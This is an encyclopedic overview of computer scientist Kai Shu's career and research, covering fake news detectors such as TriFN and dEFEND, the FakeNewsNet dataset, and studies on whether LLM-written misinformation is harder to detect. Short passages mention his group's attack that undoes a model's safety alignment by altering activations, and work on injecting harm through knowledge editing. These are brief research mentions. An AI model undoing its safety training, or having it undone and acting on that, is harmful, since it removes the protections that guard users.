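# Kai Shu: career and research, from fake news detection to the safety of language models

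## Posts, research group, collaborators and honours

Kai Shu is a computer scientist who studies false content online and the language models that can now write it. He has been an assistant professor at Emory University in Atlanta since 2024. He became known between 2017 and 2020 for methods that detect fake news on social media. Since about 2023, he and his students have also studied whether people and software can recognise false text written by a language model, whether an attacker can undo a model's safety training, and whether a small change to the facts stored in a model can make it harmful. This later work connects him to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm by accident or through misuse.

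Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. Fake news is news that contains intentionally false information, so a reporter's honest mistake does not count. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in answer to a prompt. Safety alignment is training that aims to make a model decline harmful requests and behave as its developers intend. Definitions that depend on intent are hard to apply in practice, because a detector works from an article's text and perhaps data on how it spread, neither of which records what the author meant.

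### Career

Shu earned a bachelor's degree in network engineering in 2012 and a master's in computer science in 2015, both at Chongqing University in south-western China. He was an intern at HP Labs in China under Ping Luo from 2012 to 2013. Some years before he worked on fake news, he published *Deal or Deceit* (2014) with Luo and others, on detecting cheating in distribution channels.

After a stay at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he moved to Arizona State University in September 2015 for a doctorate under Huan Liu, who works on data mining (the search for patterns in large data sets). His early papers with Liu's group dealt with recommending friends and products, and with linking the accounts that one person holds on several social networks. He turned to fake news with a 2017 survey, *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, which he wrote with Amy Sliva, Suhang Wang, Jiliang Tang and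 Liu. A textbook with Liu followed in 2019 and a dissertation on disinformation in 2020. He was also a research intern at Yahoo Research in 2018 and at Microsoft Research in 2019.

Shu completed his doctorate in July 2020 and that fall became Gladwin Development Chair Assistant Professor at Illinois Institute of Technology (Illinois Tech) in Chicago, where he directed a data mining lab. He moved to Emory in 2024, remaining an assistant professor. As of July 2026 he was recruiting postdoctoral researchers and several doctoral students there, which suggests that his group was still rebuilding.

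### Collaborators and students

Shu has kept publishing with people he met early on. His joint papers with Liu run from 2016 to 2026, and the most recent deals with editing the behaviour of AI agents, far from the subject of his doctorate. Suhang Wang, another student of Liu's who later became a professor at Pennsylvania State University, co-authored most of the central fake news papers, including the one on dEFEND, a 2019 detector that also shows which sentences and reader comments led to its verdict. He and Shu published together until at least 2022, by then on fairness. Shu began publishing with Philip S. Yu of the University of Illinois Chicago later, in 2021, with work on using readers' past preferences to detect fake news. They were still writing together in 2026, on time series.

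Min Gao of Chongqing University, Shu's old university, has published with him on false information every year from 2021 to 2026, so a good part of his recent work on detection has come from this partnership.

Five doctoral students did much of the group's work during Shu's years at Illinois Tech. Canyu Chen was the first to arrive, in fall 2021. Chen's early papers with Shu were about fairness and training models on few examples. In October 2023, Chen started and led a project in the lab called "LLMs Meet Misinformation". Chen is also first author of *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2024), the paper that did most to shift the group's research from news on social media to machine-written text. By May 2026, Chen had left the group and was a doctoral student at Northwestern University under Manling Li, and thanked Shu for "previous mentorship".

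Baixiang Huang began in January 2023 and worked in the first year on authorship analysis (working out who wrote a text from its style) and on forecasting events in space and time, such as traffic accidents. The authorship work led to the question of whether a text was written by a person or a language model. Huang then took up model editing (changing particular facts or behaviours in a trained model without retraining it) and is first author or joint first author of the group's main papers on it. During a summer internship at Amazon in 2025, Huang extended the method to personalisation. Huang records that the mentor there was Limeng Cui, who had worked with Shu on dEFEND six years earlier.

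Haoran Wang, a research assistant in the lab from fall 2022, has worked on both attacks and defences. In 2023 Wang, Shu and colleagues showed how to mislead fake news detectors by manipulating how users engage with a story. In 2024 Wang and Shu published an attack on safety alignment that alters a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it computes an answer. The defensive work includes fact-checking with language models and a method to stop a model from leaking private text from the documents it consults. Most of this work applies at test time, meaning that it acts while the model is running and leaves its training alone. Wang (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, gives the dissertation title as *Test-Time Approaches for Trustworthy Large Language Models*.

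The other two students have worked mostly on subjects other than safety, though both have co-authored some of the safety papers. Xiongxiao Xu, who has a bachelor's degree from Chongqing University and joined in spring 2022, studies time series and the management of computing hardware. Xu spent the summer of 2024 at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago. Yueqing Liang, who also joined in spring 2022, works on recommendation systems and fairness. She also led the development of a benchmark that tests language models on the work of the United Nations.

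Only Huang and Wang followed Shu to Emory. They were still teaching assistants in Chicago in fall 2024 and were working at Emory by spring 2025. Xu was still at Illinois Tech in May 2025. Liang was there in January 2026 and still named Shu as her adviser, so he has continued to supervise students at Illinois Tech since leaving.

None of the five had finished a doctorate when they last reported their status, so it is too early to judge Shu as a supervisor by where his graduates go. Wang's doctorate was in progress in April 2026. Liang passed her comprehensive examination in November 2025 and expects to graduate in December 2026. Baixiang Huang was still a doctoral candidate in June 2026 and also expects to graduate in December 2026.

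### Honours

Shu has a fairly long list of honours for someone six years past the doctorate. The table sorts them by what they measure.

| What the honour rewards | Honours |
|---|---|
| A finished dissertation | Arizona State Dean's Dissertation Award (2020); BenchCouncil Distinguished Doctoral Dissertation Award (2021) |
| A proposal for public or university support | National Science Foundation CAREER award (2024); National Science Foundation NAIRR Pilot award (2025); Emory University Research Committee award (2025) |
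| Research that a company wants to support | Google Cloud research credits (2021); Cisco Faculty Research Awards (2022, 2023, 2025); Meta Research Award, finalist only (2022); Microsoft Accelerate Foundation Models Research award (2023) |
| Citations | AMiner's AI 2000 list, honourable mention (2022, 2023, 2025); Stanford's World's Top 2% Scientists (2025) |
| Selection by an employer, agency or society | AAAI New Faculty Highlights (2023); DARPA AI Forward scholarship (2023); Illinois Tech College of Computing Dean's Excellence in Research Award (2024) |

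The dissertation prizes are the most direct judgement of completed research, though they concern fake news detection, not language models. The citation rankings show that other researchers use Shu's work, but not that its results are reliable. They also favour anyone who writes an early survey of a growing field, as Shu did in 2017, because later papers tend to cite the survey in their introductions.

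The company awards are evidence that firms find the research useful, and they pay for students and computing time. They also call for some caution, because a funder can take part in the research. Cisco has funded the group's work on factual language models and knowledge editing, and Ali Payani of Cisco is a co-author on several of the group's papers, including *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2025). This is ordinary practice in computer science, and nothing suggests that it has biased a result.

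Of these honours, the CAREER award is probably the best evidence of his standing among peers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, gives it to early-career faculty for a plan of about five years. Chen, who helped write the proposal, gives the amount as $499,819 for 2024 to 2029.

### What the CAREER project funds

The project is about fairness, in the sense that a model should not work markedly worse for one group of people than for another. Casey Moffitt, in *Kai Shu’s NSF CAREER Award Supports Journey to Fair AI*, an article for Illinois Tech, illustrates the problem with a model that predicts diabetes from electronic health records. The model is right for 85% of patients overall, but for 70% of men and 90% of women. These figures are hypothetical, and they reward a second look. A man in the example is three times as likely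 as a woman to get a wrong prediction (30% against 10%). For the two rates to average 85%, three quarters of the patients must be women:

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 70% = 85%

The overall figure looks respectable because the model performs badly on the smaller group, and errors there have little effect on the total. Shu's stated aim is to bring the two rates close together without losing much overall accuracy.

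Researchers already had methods for that when the project began. Its subject is three conditions under which those methods break down:

- The data shift. A model may treat men and women equally well on the records it learned from and lose that balance at another hospital, or a few years later when the patients have changed.
- The demographic data are private. Existing methods need to know each person's exact sex, race or age in order to compare groups, and privacy law and people's own reluctance often put that out of reach. Correcting for unfairness can also make private information easier to extract.
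- Someone has poisoned the data. An attacker can slip corrupted examples into the training set, or manipulate the data that the model receives once it is in use, so as to widen the gap between groups on purpose.

Shu told Moffitt that discarding biased data is not feasible, and that the algorithm must instead model the bias and correct for it. That seems right at least for health records, where nobody has a large unbiased dataset.

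Shu's students had worked on parts of this before it was funded. In 2022, Chen, Liang and Xu wrote with him about fair classification when most people's sensitive attributes are private, and in 2023 Liang and Chen wrote about transferring fairness from one domain to another. Liang later worked on *FABLE* (2025), a paper on how an attacker could make software that detects abusive language treat groups unfairly.

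The project is partly about AI safety. It covers malicious instructions that strengthen bias in a language model's output, and defending a model against such instructions is clearly a safety problem. Most of the rest concerns unequal error rates in prediction, which many people would classify as AI ethics.

The group's other grants, according to Huang, include an NSF project on disinformation, a Department of Homeland Security project on misinformation in the era of language models, and an NSF project for open-source tools that detect anomalies in data.

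### How far the turn to safety goes

His recent papers give a better measure than his grants. By July 2026 Shu had twelve conference papers dated that year. Sorted by subject, five of them belong to misinformation, privacy, trustworthiness or model editing:

- two on model editing, one about whether editing can inject harm into a language model and one about steering the ethical behaviour of AI agents;
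- one on reducing the leakage of private text;
- one on guidelines and tests for the trustworthiness of generative models, on which Shu is one of a great many authors;
- one on detecting fake news written by language models, with Gao and colleagues.

The other seven are two benchmarks for clinical prediction and decisions, a survey of memory in systems with several AI agents, a method for filling gaps in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), a test of whether models can find anomalies in time series, Liang's United Nations benchmark, and a method for reducing the energy that graphics processors use.

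The count depends on how safety is defined. A benchmark that shows where a language model fails at clinical decisions tests reliability, and counting reliability as safety could raise the total from five to seven. Under a stricter definition, limited to harmful behaviour and deliberate misuse, the two editing papers would certainly qualify but the others might not. Five out of twelve is a fair middle estimate, which makes safety a substantial interest of the group but not its whole programme. Shu presents the work similarly on his Emory home page, where "Large Foundation Models: factuality, reliability, safety" is the last of five research interests, after social good, trustworthy AI, imperfect data and applied machine learning.

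Four of Shu's eight conference papers in 2019 were about detecting fake news, compared with one of twelve in 2026. Language models or other generative models are the subject or main tool of eleven of the 2026 papers, and the exception is about graphics processors. His research has therefore turned mainly towards language models in general, and safety is one of several aspects of them that he studies.

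## Detecting fake news from text and social context

Shu became known for detectors built before language models could write a convincing false article on request, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what a detector can do now. The way he and his colleagues framed the problem remains more relevant.

In *Fake News Detection on Social Media*, Shu, Sliva and colleagues (2017) defined fake news as news that is both intentionally and verifiably false, which excludes conspiracy theories that are hard to prove true or false. In their formulation, a detector takes an article and a record of who posted about it, what they wrote and when, and returns 1 for fake or 0 for not fake. They acknowledged that most research tested only whether a story was false and ignored intent.

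### Why text alone is a poor guide

People who write fake news imitate the style of real news so that readers will believe it. A fake story may also cite true evidence in a misleading context, so that many of its sentences would pass a fact-check. Comparing its claims with a database of known facts often fails too, because fake news tends to be about events too recent for the database to cover.

The writer of a fake story has less control over its social context than over its text. A detector can use information about the accounts that share the story (such as their age and followers), the replies, and the network through which the story spreads. Because few fake news detectors did this in 2017, many of the survey's examples came from research on rumours.

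The survey also warned that engagement data are noisy and incomplete, and that bots can make a story look popular. Wang, Dou and colleagues later exploited this weakness in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023).

### TriFN: publishers, news items and users

In *Beyond News Contents*, Shu, Wang and Liu (2017) presented TriFN, a fake news detector that uses social context. They assumed that strongly partisan publishers are more likely to publish fake news and that users with low credibility are more likely to share it.

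The inputs are the words of each news item, the friendships among users, a record of who shared what, the publisher of each item, the political leaning of some publishers, and verdicts on some of the items. The output is a verdict on the remaining items. TriFN describes every item and every user by ten numbers, and chooses these numbers to make the following sum as small as possible:

‖X − DVᵀ‖² + α‖Y ⊙ (A − UTUᵀ)‖² + β Σ Gᵢⱼ‖Uᵢ − Dⱼ‖² + γ‖e ⊙ (B̄Dq − o)‖² + η‖D_L p − y_L‖² + λR

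Each term measures one kind of error, and the Greek letters set how much each kind matters.

- **Words.** X counts the words in each item. The first term is small when the items' numbers (D) and the words' numbers (V) together reproduce those counts.
- **Friendships.** A records who is friends with whom. The second term is small when the users' numbers (U) predict this. T governs how the numbers combine, and Y selects which pairs of users count.
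- **Sharing.** The third term is small when users lie close to the items they share. If user i has credibility c, the weight Gᵢⱼ is c for a true item and 1 − c for a fake one, and it is zero if the user did not share the item. A user with credibility 0.9 is therefore drawn strongly towards true items and only weakly towards fake ones.
- **Publishers.** B̄D averages the items of each publisher. The fourth term is small when this average, weighted by q, predicts the publisher's leaning o (−1 for left, 0 for neutral, 1 for right). The factor e removes publishers whose leaning is unknown.
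- **Verdicts.** The fifth term is small when a weighted sum of an item's numbers, with weights p, matches the known verdict (1 for fake, −1 for true).
- **Restraint.** R penalises large numbers, so that the model does not merely memorise its training data.

TriFN then applies the weights p to each unlabelled item and reads the verdict from the sign of the result.

The leanings come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, but TriFN has to infer the credibility scores itself. It groups users who behave alike and gives low scores to members of large groups, on the theory that unreliable accounts coordinate. A large group of honest people with similar habits would presumably also get low scores.

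The formula is also odd in that its sharing term covers only items whose verdict is already known, because G depends on the verdict. Who shared a new item therefore has no direct effect on that item's numbers. Sharing helps only indirectly, by shaping what the model learns from the labelled items.

Shu and his co-authors evaluated TriFN on 182 items checked by BuzzFeed and 240 checked by PolitiFact, with half of each set fake. They trained it on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest.

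| Evidence used | Accuracy, BuzzFeed | Accuracy, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Text: rhetorical structure | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Text: psychological word categories | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| Sharers only | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| Text and sharers, better of two combinations | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| TriFN | 86.4% | 87.8% |

The gap between the results from text and those from sharers is large enough to take seriously. TriFN's own lead is less certain because a PolitiFact test set holds only 48 items, so a lead of four points amounts to about two articles, although averaging over repeated random splits helps somewhat. With only the engagement from the first 48 hours, TriFN still had an F1 score above 80% on both datasets, though two days is a long time for a news story. F1 combines the share of fake items that a detector catches with the share of the items it flags that are fake.

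### FakeNewsNet and its labels

These test sets were an early version of FakeNewsNet, a data collection that the group later enlarged. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) describes 23,196 articles. The political part has 432 fake and 624 real articles, and the celebrity part has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real ones. The collection also includes the tweets that spread the articles, replies, likes, retweets, user profiles, follower networks, and times and places where available.

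With the collection, the group could describe how fake news spreads as well as detect it. In a sample of 10,000 users, bot-detection software classified about 22% of those involved with fake news as bots, compared with about 9% for real news. Most of the accounts that spread fake news were therefore probably human.

In a July 2020 interview with ASU Now, *ASU professor, doctoral student develop program to detect 'fake news'*, Shu said that the group took its labels from journalists and experts at fact-checking sites and did not itself decide what was fake. That is accurate for the political part, which uses PolitiFact's verdicts, but only half true of the celebrity part. The fact-checking site GossipCop scored celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and the group counted those below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories fell below 5, which left too few true ones, so the group collected articles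 from the entertainment site E! Online and assumed they were all true.

This is a serious weakness, because a detector can do well on the celebrity part by learning to recognise E! Online. For example, 99.7% of the real celebrity articles have images, compared with 31% of the fake ones. A rule that labelled articles with images real and the rest fake would be right about 92% of the time without using the text. Shu's main detectors do not use images, but the website's house style could give them a similar shortcut.

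The political labels have a milder problem. Fact-checkers choose which stories to examine, so a detector trained on their verdicts learns to match them on the kinds of stories fact-checkers choose.

Twitter's rules also prevented the group from distributing the full data, so the group published article addresses, tweet identifiers and software that let other researchers download the rest from Twitter. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023, which made the collection much harder to rebuild. Deleted tweets can't be recovered even with access, so two teams that downloaded the collection at different times may have tested their detectors on different data.

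### dEFEND: a verdict with reasons

TriFN gives a verdict without a reason, which is of limited use to a journalist who must decide what to check. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, tried to provide both at once. Their detector takes the sentences of an article and the comments that readers posted about it. It returns a probability that the article is fake, a ranking of the sentences most worth checking, and a ranking of the comments that best explain the verdict. It works in four steps:

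1. Neural networks that read words in order turn each sentence and each comment into a list of numbers.
2. The model scores how closely every comment relates to every sentence. In symbols, F = tanh(CᵀWS), where S holds the sentences, C the comments, and W weights that the model learns.
3. From these scores it gives each sentence a weight that depends on the comments, and each comment a weight that depends on the sentences. This is co-attention. The weights add up to 1 across the sentences and again across the comments.
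4. It takes the weighted average of the sentences and that of the comments, joins the two, and computes the probability from the result.

The model learns its weights only from training to predict whether a story is fake, without labels showing which comments are good explanations. Sorting the comments by those weights produces the explanation.

In the 2020 interview, Shu gave the example of a false story that the president was giving citizenship to some Iranians. The claim in the version that dEFEND analysed was that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians during the nuclear negotiations. One reader objected that "the president does not have the power to give citizenship", and dEFEND ranked this comment first, with a weight of 0.0160. The comment directly answers the story's central claim, and a journalist would know what to look up.

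The other comments are less impressive. An irrelevant one received a weight of 0.0080, only slightly below the 0.0086 for a reader's question about whether graft and payoffs were not normally an offence. The paper counts this question as explanatory, although the reader seems to have believed the story. dEFEND also does not check whether comments are correct. A high weight means that a comment was useful for prediction, but it may not be a good reason to call the story fake.

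Paid online workers also favoured dEFEND. For each of 50 fake articles, three workers compared its top five comments with those of an earlier model, and they preferred dEFEND's in 98 of 150 judgements. When workers rated the comments one by one, dEFEND's top five had a precision of 0.67, against 0.51 for the earlier model, so about a third of the comments dEFEND chose explained little.

Averaged over five random splits, dEFEND's accuracy was 90.4% on 415 PolitiFact articles and 80.8% on 5,816 GossipCop articles. (Moffitt, in *Computer Science Professor to Expand Award-Winning Fake News Research*, gives an average of 85% for Shu's model, which is close to the mean of these two figures.) Labeling every article "fake" would have been 65% accurate on the PolitiFact set, and labeling every article "real" would have been 62% accurate on the GossipCop set. All the articles had at least three comments,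 so the results do not apply to stories that nobody has discussed yet.

In the same experiment, a neural network that used only the article's text reached 83.7% on PolitiFact, close to the 84.6% of the best model that used only comments. The large advantage of social context in the TriFN experiments therefore seems to have come partly from the crude text features used there. By 2019, text alone had become more useful for detecting fake news, at least on this dataset, though combining it with comments still helped.

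### Weak social supervision

Both detectors need expert verdicts, which are slow and expensive to get, whereas likes, shares and comments are plentiful. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) proposed using this engagement as a cheap but unreliable substitute for expert labels. Engagement can constrain what a model learns, as in TriFN's assumption about credible users, or supply the labels directly. This idea became central to Shu's prize-winning dissertation, which applied it to accuracy, explanation, early detection and transfer between subjects.

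Early detection shows the idea most clearly. Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News*, wrote three rules that label an old article as fake by looking at the people who shared it:

- their sentiment about it varies widely (right for 59% of GossipCop articles with known verdicts);
- their average political bias, to the left or right, is high (right for 74%);
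- their average credibility is low (right for 74%).

These rates are probably a little flattering, since the team set each rule's threshold on labelled articles from the same source.

Several poor rules can be better than one. As an illustration, suppose that three rules are each right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

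0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

A majority vote is right less often if the rules tend to fail on the same articles, and only 70% of the time if they always fail together. Shu's rules all examine the same group of sharers, so their errors are likely to be somewhat correlated. Even if the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right only about 77% of the time, given the rules' actual accuracy rates.

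The 2020 method trains a text model on a small set of expert labels and, separately, on the labels from each rule, rather than relying on a vote. A second network gives every rule-made label a weight between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these weights to improve the text model's performance on held-back expert-labelled articles. The method uses information about sharers only during training, so the trained model can classify a new article from its text alone, before anyone has shared it.

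The results below are for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that represents text but does not hold a conversation.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy, GossipCop | Accuracy, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 76% | 77% |
| Rule-made labels only | 74% | 60% |
| Both, treated as equally reliable | 79% | 73% |
| Both, with learned weights | 80% | 82% |

Weak labels thus helped when added to expert labels but did worse when used in their place. It is less clear why the full method did best. On GossipCop, the network gave labels from the sentiment rule an average weight of 0.85 and those from the other two rules 0.86, although the sentiment rule was much less accurate. Since the average weights hardly distinguished good rules from bad ones, some of the gain may come from learning from each rule separately.

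The rules may have scored only 60% on PolitiFact because the team had few political labels and reused the thresholds it had set on celebrity news. Fake news detectors in general also transfer poorly to new subjects. Liu told ASU Now that changing topics were the main challenge in learning from news, and Shu gave the example of COVID-19, when models built for politics faced false claims about health. In 2021 and 2022, he and several co-authors published papers on adapting detectors to new domains.

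### Detection since 2020

Two books collect the work of this period. Shu and Liu's textbook *Detecting Fake News on Social Media* (2019) includes dEFEND. They also edited *Disinformation, Misinformation, and Fake News in Social Media* (2020) with Suhang Wang and Dongwon Lee. It has chapters by many researchers and is the better guide to the field beyond Shu's group.

Detectors published after dEFEND have also used co-attention. *GCAN* (2020) used it to match the words of a tweet with the users who retweeted it, so it does not need comments. *EMIF* (2024) applied it to news sentences and comments, much as dEFEND had, and described it as widely adopted for such tasks.

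Shu's publications have moved towards checking claims against evidence. Emory University's list includes a 2023 system that retrieves evidence in several steps, another from that year that verifies claims with a language model and explains the result, and a 2025 benchmark of claims that require combining several pieces of text and images. This approach suits new stories better because it can work before readers have reacted and does not need Twitter's data. But it needs reliable evidence, which often does not exist for breaking news. Some of the work still uses social context, including a 2024 paper that combines images with the way a story spreads. By 2026, the group's detection work had turned to articles written by language models.

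## Testing whether misinformation written by language models is harder to detect

Shu's early detectors learned from false stories written by people. A language model can rewrite such a story in a new style in seconds and produce stories much faster than fact-checkers can label them. A detector may therefore soon have to classify text unlike anything in its training data.

While at Illinois Tech, Shu won a grant from the US Department of Homeland Security. He told Moffitt at the time, in *Diminishing Damage in the Disinformation Age*, that detectors trained mainly on human-written misinformation "may be less effective" on text from language models, and that such text might also do more harm. The project aims to detect machine-written misinformation, tell human authors from "AI authors", and explain the verdicts.

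### The experiment

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked whether misinformation written by language models will cause more harm than misinformation written by humans. To approach this, they asked the narrower question of whether it is harder to detect. They reasoned that if people and software miss a false text more often after a model has reworded it, the new wording must be more deceptive. The paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

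Chen and Shu first distinguished accidental from deliberate misinformation. The accidental kind is hallucination, false content that a model produces though nobody requested it. They attribute it to the way models generate text one piece at a time and to their lack of up-to-date information. Someone who wants an ordinary news story may therefore get one with invented dates, names and quotations. In deliberate generation, the user wants a false text and either supplies the content or leaves it to the model.

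Their dataset, LLMFake, starts from 587 false items written by people: 270 political and 231 celebrity stories from FakeNewsNet, and 86 items about COVID-19 from another collection. Seven models each produced three versions of every item: a paraphrase, a rewrite in a more sober style, and a new article expanded from its opening sentences. This gave 12,327 texts. The models were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and three sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open models. Smaller sets contain hallucinated news, stories ChatGPT made up on request, and true articles it falsified.

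Only the paraphrased, rewritten and expanded items allow a comparison of style, because each began as a false story written by a person. The hallucinated news items cover different subjects. One describes the mental health benefits of gardening and cites an institute that does not exist. Readers have little reason to doubt such a story and cannot check its details from the text, so a low detection rate for hallucinated news is not evidence that a model's prose is more deceptive than a person's.

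### What people and software caught

Ten workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged 650 items as factual or nonfactual from reading alone. The table shows the share of false items they caught, next to GPT-4's results on ChatGPT's versions of the political stories.

| False items | Ten people | GPT-4, answering directly | GPT-4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 40.7% | 48.6% | 62.6% |
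| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% | 56.0% |
| Rewritten | 24.2% | 34.8% | 53.6% |
| Expanded from the opening | 21.4% | 22.0% | 41.6% |
| Hallucinated news | 9.6% | 10.0% | not given |

Paraphrasing made too little difference to people's detection rate to rule out chance (p = 0.24). Rewriting and expansion made large differences. Nine of the ten workers caught a smaller share of the rewritten items than of the human-written ones, and all ten caught a smaller share of the expanded ones.

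It is less certain that the meaning stayed the same. Chen and Shu's main evidence is a plot in which the reworded texts largely overlap with the originals, which shows that the subjects are similar but not that each text kept its claims. In one of their examples, the original says that Barack Obama is planning a coup in his retirement, while the rewritten version says that he has "undertaken strategic efforts which have raised concerns". The second claim is much weaker, so a reader who calls it factual has accepted less false information. Expansion also changes the content, since the model has to invent most of the article.

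The automatic detectors were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama 2 models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. None was trained on labelled examples for the task. Chen and Shu chose them because labels for machine-written misinformation are hard to get, and because earlier studies had found that such models could outperform trained detectors. The study therefore did not test what Shu told Moffitt about detectors trained on human-written text.

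The results varied with the subject. On political stories, all three kinds of rewording by ChatGPT clearly lowered detection. On celebrity stories, none of them clearly lowered it, and GPT-4 with reasoning caught slightly more of the paraphrased items (30.0%) than of the originals (26.3%). On COVID-19, paraphrasing had no clear effect, but GPT-4 with reasoning caught 81.0% of the originals, 73.3% of the rewritten items and 52.7% of the expanded ones.

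Some of the largest drops in detection came from Vicuna, not ChatGPT. When the largest Vicuna model rewrote the political stories, GPT-4 with reasoning caught only 18.4% of them. This is odd if skilful writing deceives detectors, since Vicuna was generally the weaker model. It may have blurred the original claims more. Chen and Shu conclude that machine-written misinformation "can be harder" to detect, and the results support that wording but not a general rule.

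### From harder to detect to more harmful

The workers judged only false items, so the test measured how often they caught a fake, but not how often they would have called true news false. Workers guessing at random would have caught half the fakes, more than these workers caught even among the human-written items, so they evidently leaned towards answering "factual".

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they would also have doubted 30% of true stories in the style of the originals, but only 10% of true stories in a sober style. Subtracting false alarms from catches gives:

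human-written: 40.7 − 30 = 10.7 points
rewritten: 24.2 − 10 = 14.2 points

On these invented figures, the workers would be slightly better at telling true stories from false ones when the style is sober, even though they would catch fewer fakes. The results for software have the same problem. In Chen and Shu's defence, the catch rate is the more relevant figure for deception, because a reader who believes a false story is misled however well they judge true ones. But false alarms matter just as much to a platform that must decide what to remove.

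Human studies since then have not settled the question. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) included true news as well as fakes written by a newer model, GPT-4o. South Africans were better than outsiders at recognising true news about their country, but worse at spotting the fakes. They may have been more willing to believe what they read, which would have looked like poor detection in a test with only false items.

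In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news texts on one scale from machine to human and on another from fake to legitimate. Ratings of texts from six models, including GPT-4o, overlapped almost completely with those of human-written texts. Machine-written text was about as believable as human text, but not more so. The study is a weak basis for that comparison, though, because about 98% of its items came from models. Its numbers are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, which is about two each, but gives a minimum of five.

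Loth's team also found that accuracy fell after about 30 items, so the judgments of workers who rated 650 may be less reliable. According to *Can Humans Tell?*, tired participants answered "fake" more often, which would have raised the scores in Chen and Shu's test. The team's *Industrialized Deception* (2026) instead reports that long exposure lowers the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. Chen and Shu shuffled the items, so neither effect is likely to explain the gaps between the sets.

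Two experiments with 1,223 participants in total came closer to measuring harm. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a misleading machine-written article affected people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI. Debunking the article reduced its influence, and adding a warning beforehand removed the rest. The experiments show that machine-written text can mislead, but not that it misleads more than human-written text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that simulated readers found machine-written false claims slightly less believable than matched claims from fact-checkers' files. This result deserves little weight because simulated readers are a poor substitute for people.

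Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, dispute that more deceptive misinformation would do more harm. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Its main consumers seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions, and they already have more than they can read. Better fakes would also go largely unseen, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. The main difficulty is reaching people, and better text does not make that easier. To tip the balance toward misleading content, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.

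The 2024 elections gave this view some support. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects many had predicted did not occur, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered more. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in US general elections. The 2024 results may not hold for later models and campaigns.

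The argument is persuasive for elections in rich democracies, where most of its evidence comes from. It applies less well to hallucinations, which *Misinformation reloaded?* mostly sets aside, because they reach people who asked an honest question and didn't want false information. Averages can also hide the damage from a single story. *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (Chen and Shu, 2023) cites a sharp fall in the share price of the Chinese company iFlytek after a false report written by a chatbot. Distribution also depends on detection, because a platform can't limit the spread of a false post that it fails to recognise.

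Evidence from the social network X is mixed. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 posts that users had flagged as misleading, and identified 7.3% as AI-generated. These were more likely to go viral than the other misleading posts, but a language model rated them less believable and less harmful, and people checked a sample of its ratings. Most of the AI-generated posts contained images or video. The 7.3% omits the most deceptive cases, because a post counted as AI-generated only if a user's note identified it as such.

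The warning that misinformation written by language models "may cause more harm" is therefore reasonable, particularly for isolated incidents and honest users of chatbots, but the detection study is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would require an experiment that compared people's beliefs or actions after they read human-written and machine-written versions of the same false story.

### Models as a tool against misinformation

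*Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, a survey published in *AI Magazine* in 2024, presents language models as both a threat and a tool. It cites more than 650 works and reports no new experiments. Chen and Shu give three reasons to use models as detectors: they store a lot of knowledge, they can reason about a claim without training on labelled examples, and they can use search engines and other tools. A model can also explain its verdict in sentences, whereas dEFEND could only pick out existing comments. Chen and Shu also suggest using models to write convincing corrections or to warn people before they see a false claim.

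They recommend countering the threat by reducing hallucination, strengthening safety training, building better detectors and educating the public. They concede in the ICLR paper that filtering users' requests may not stop models from rewording false text, because a request need not reveal that the text is false. They also warned in 2023 that autonomous agents might one day produce and adapt misinformation without detailed human instructions.

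According to the survey, nobody had yet used language models to trace misinformation to its source. In *Model Attribution in LLM-Generated Disinformation*, Beigi, Chen and colleagues (2024) took up the related problem of identifying which model wrote a false text. The work was done with Huan Liu's group, again with Homeland Security funding. Identifying the model is difficult because the same model writes differently when it paraphrases, rewrites or expands text, so a classifier may learn to recognise the task instead of the model.

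Their method trains BERT, an earlier language model that represents text as numbers, to place texts by the same model close together whatever the task. For a text with representation zᵢ, the added training penalty is:

−(1/|P|) Σₚ log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)]

P contains the other texts in the batch by the same model, and the sum over a covers all the other texts. The penalty is small when zᵢ resembles the texts in P more than the rest, and τ controls how sharply the method distinguishes near texts from far ones. Beigi and colleagues trained on two of the three tasks and tested on the third. Guessing among the three candidate models would be right about 33% of the time.

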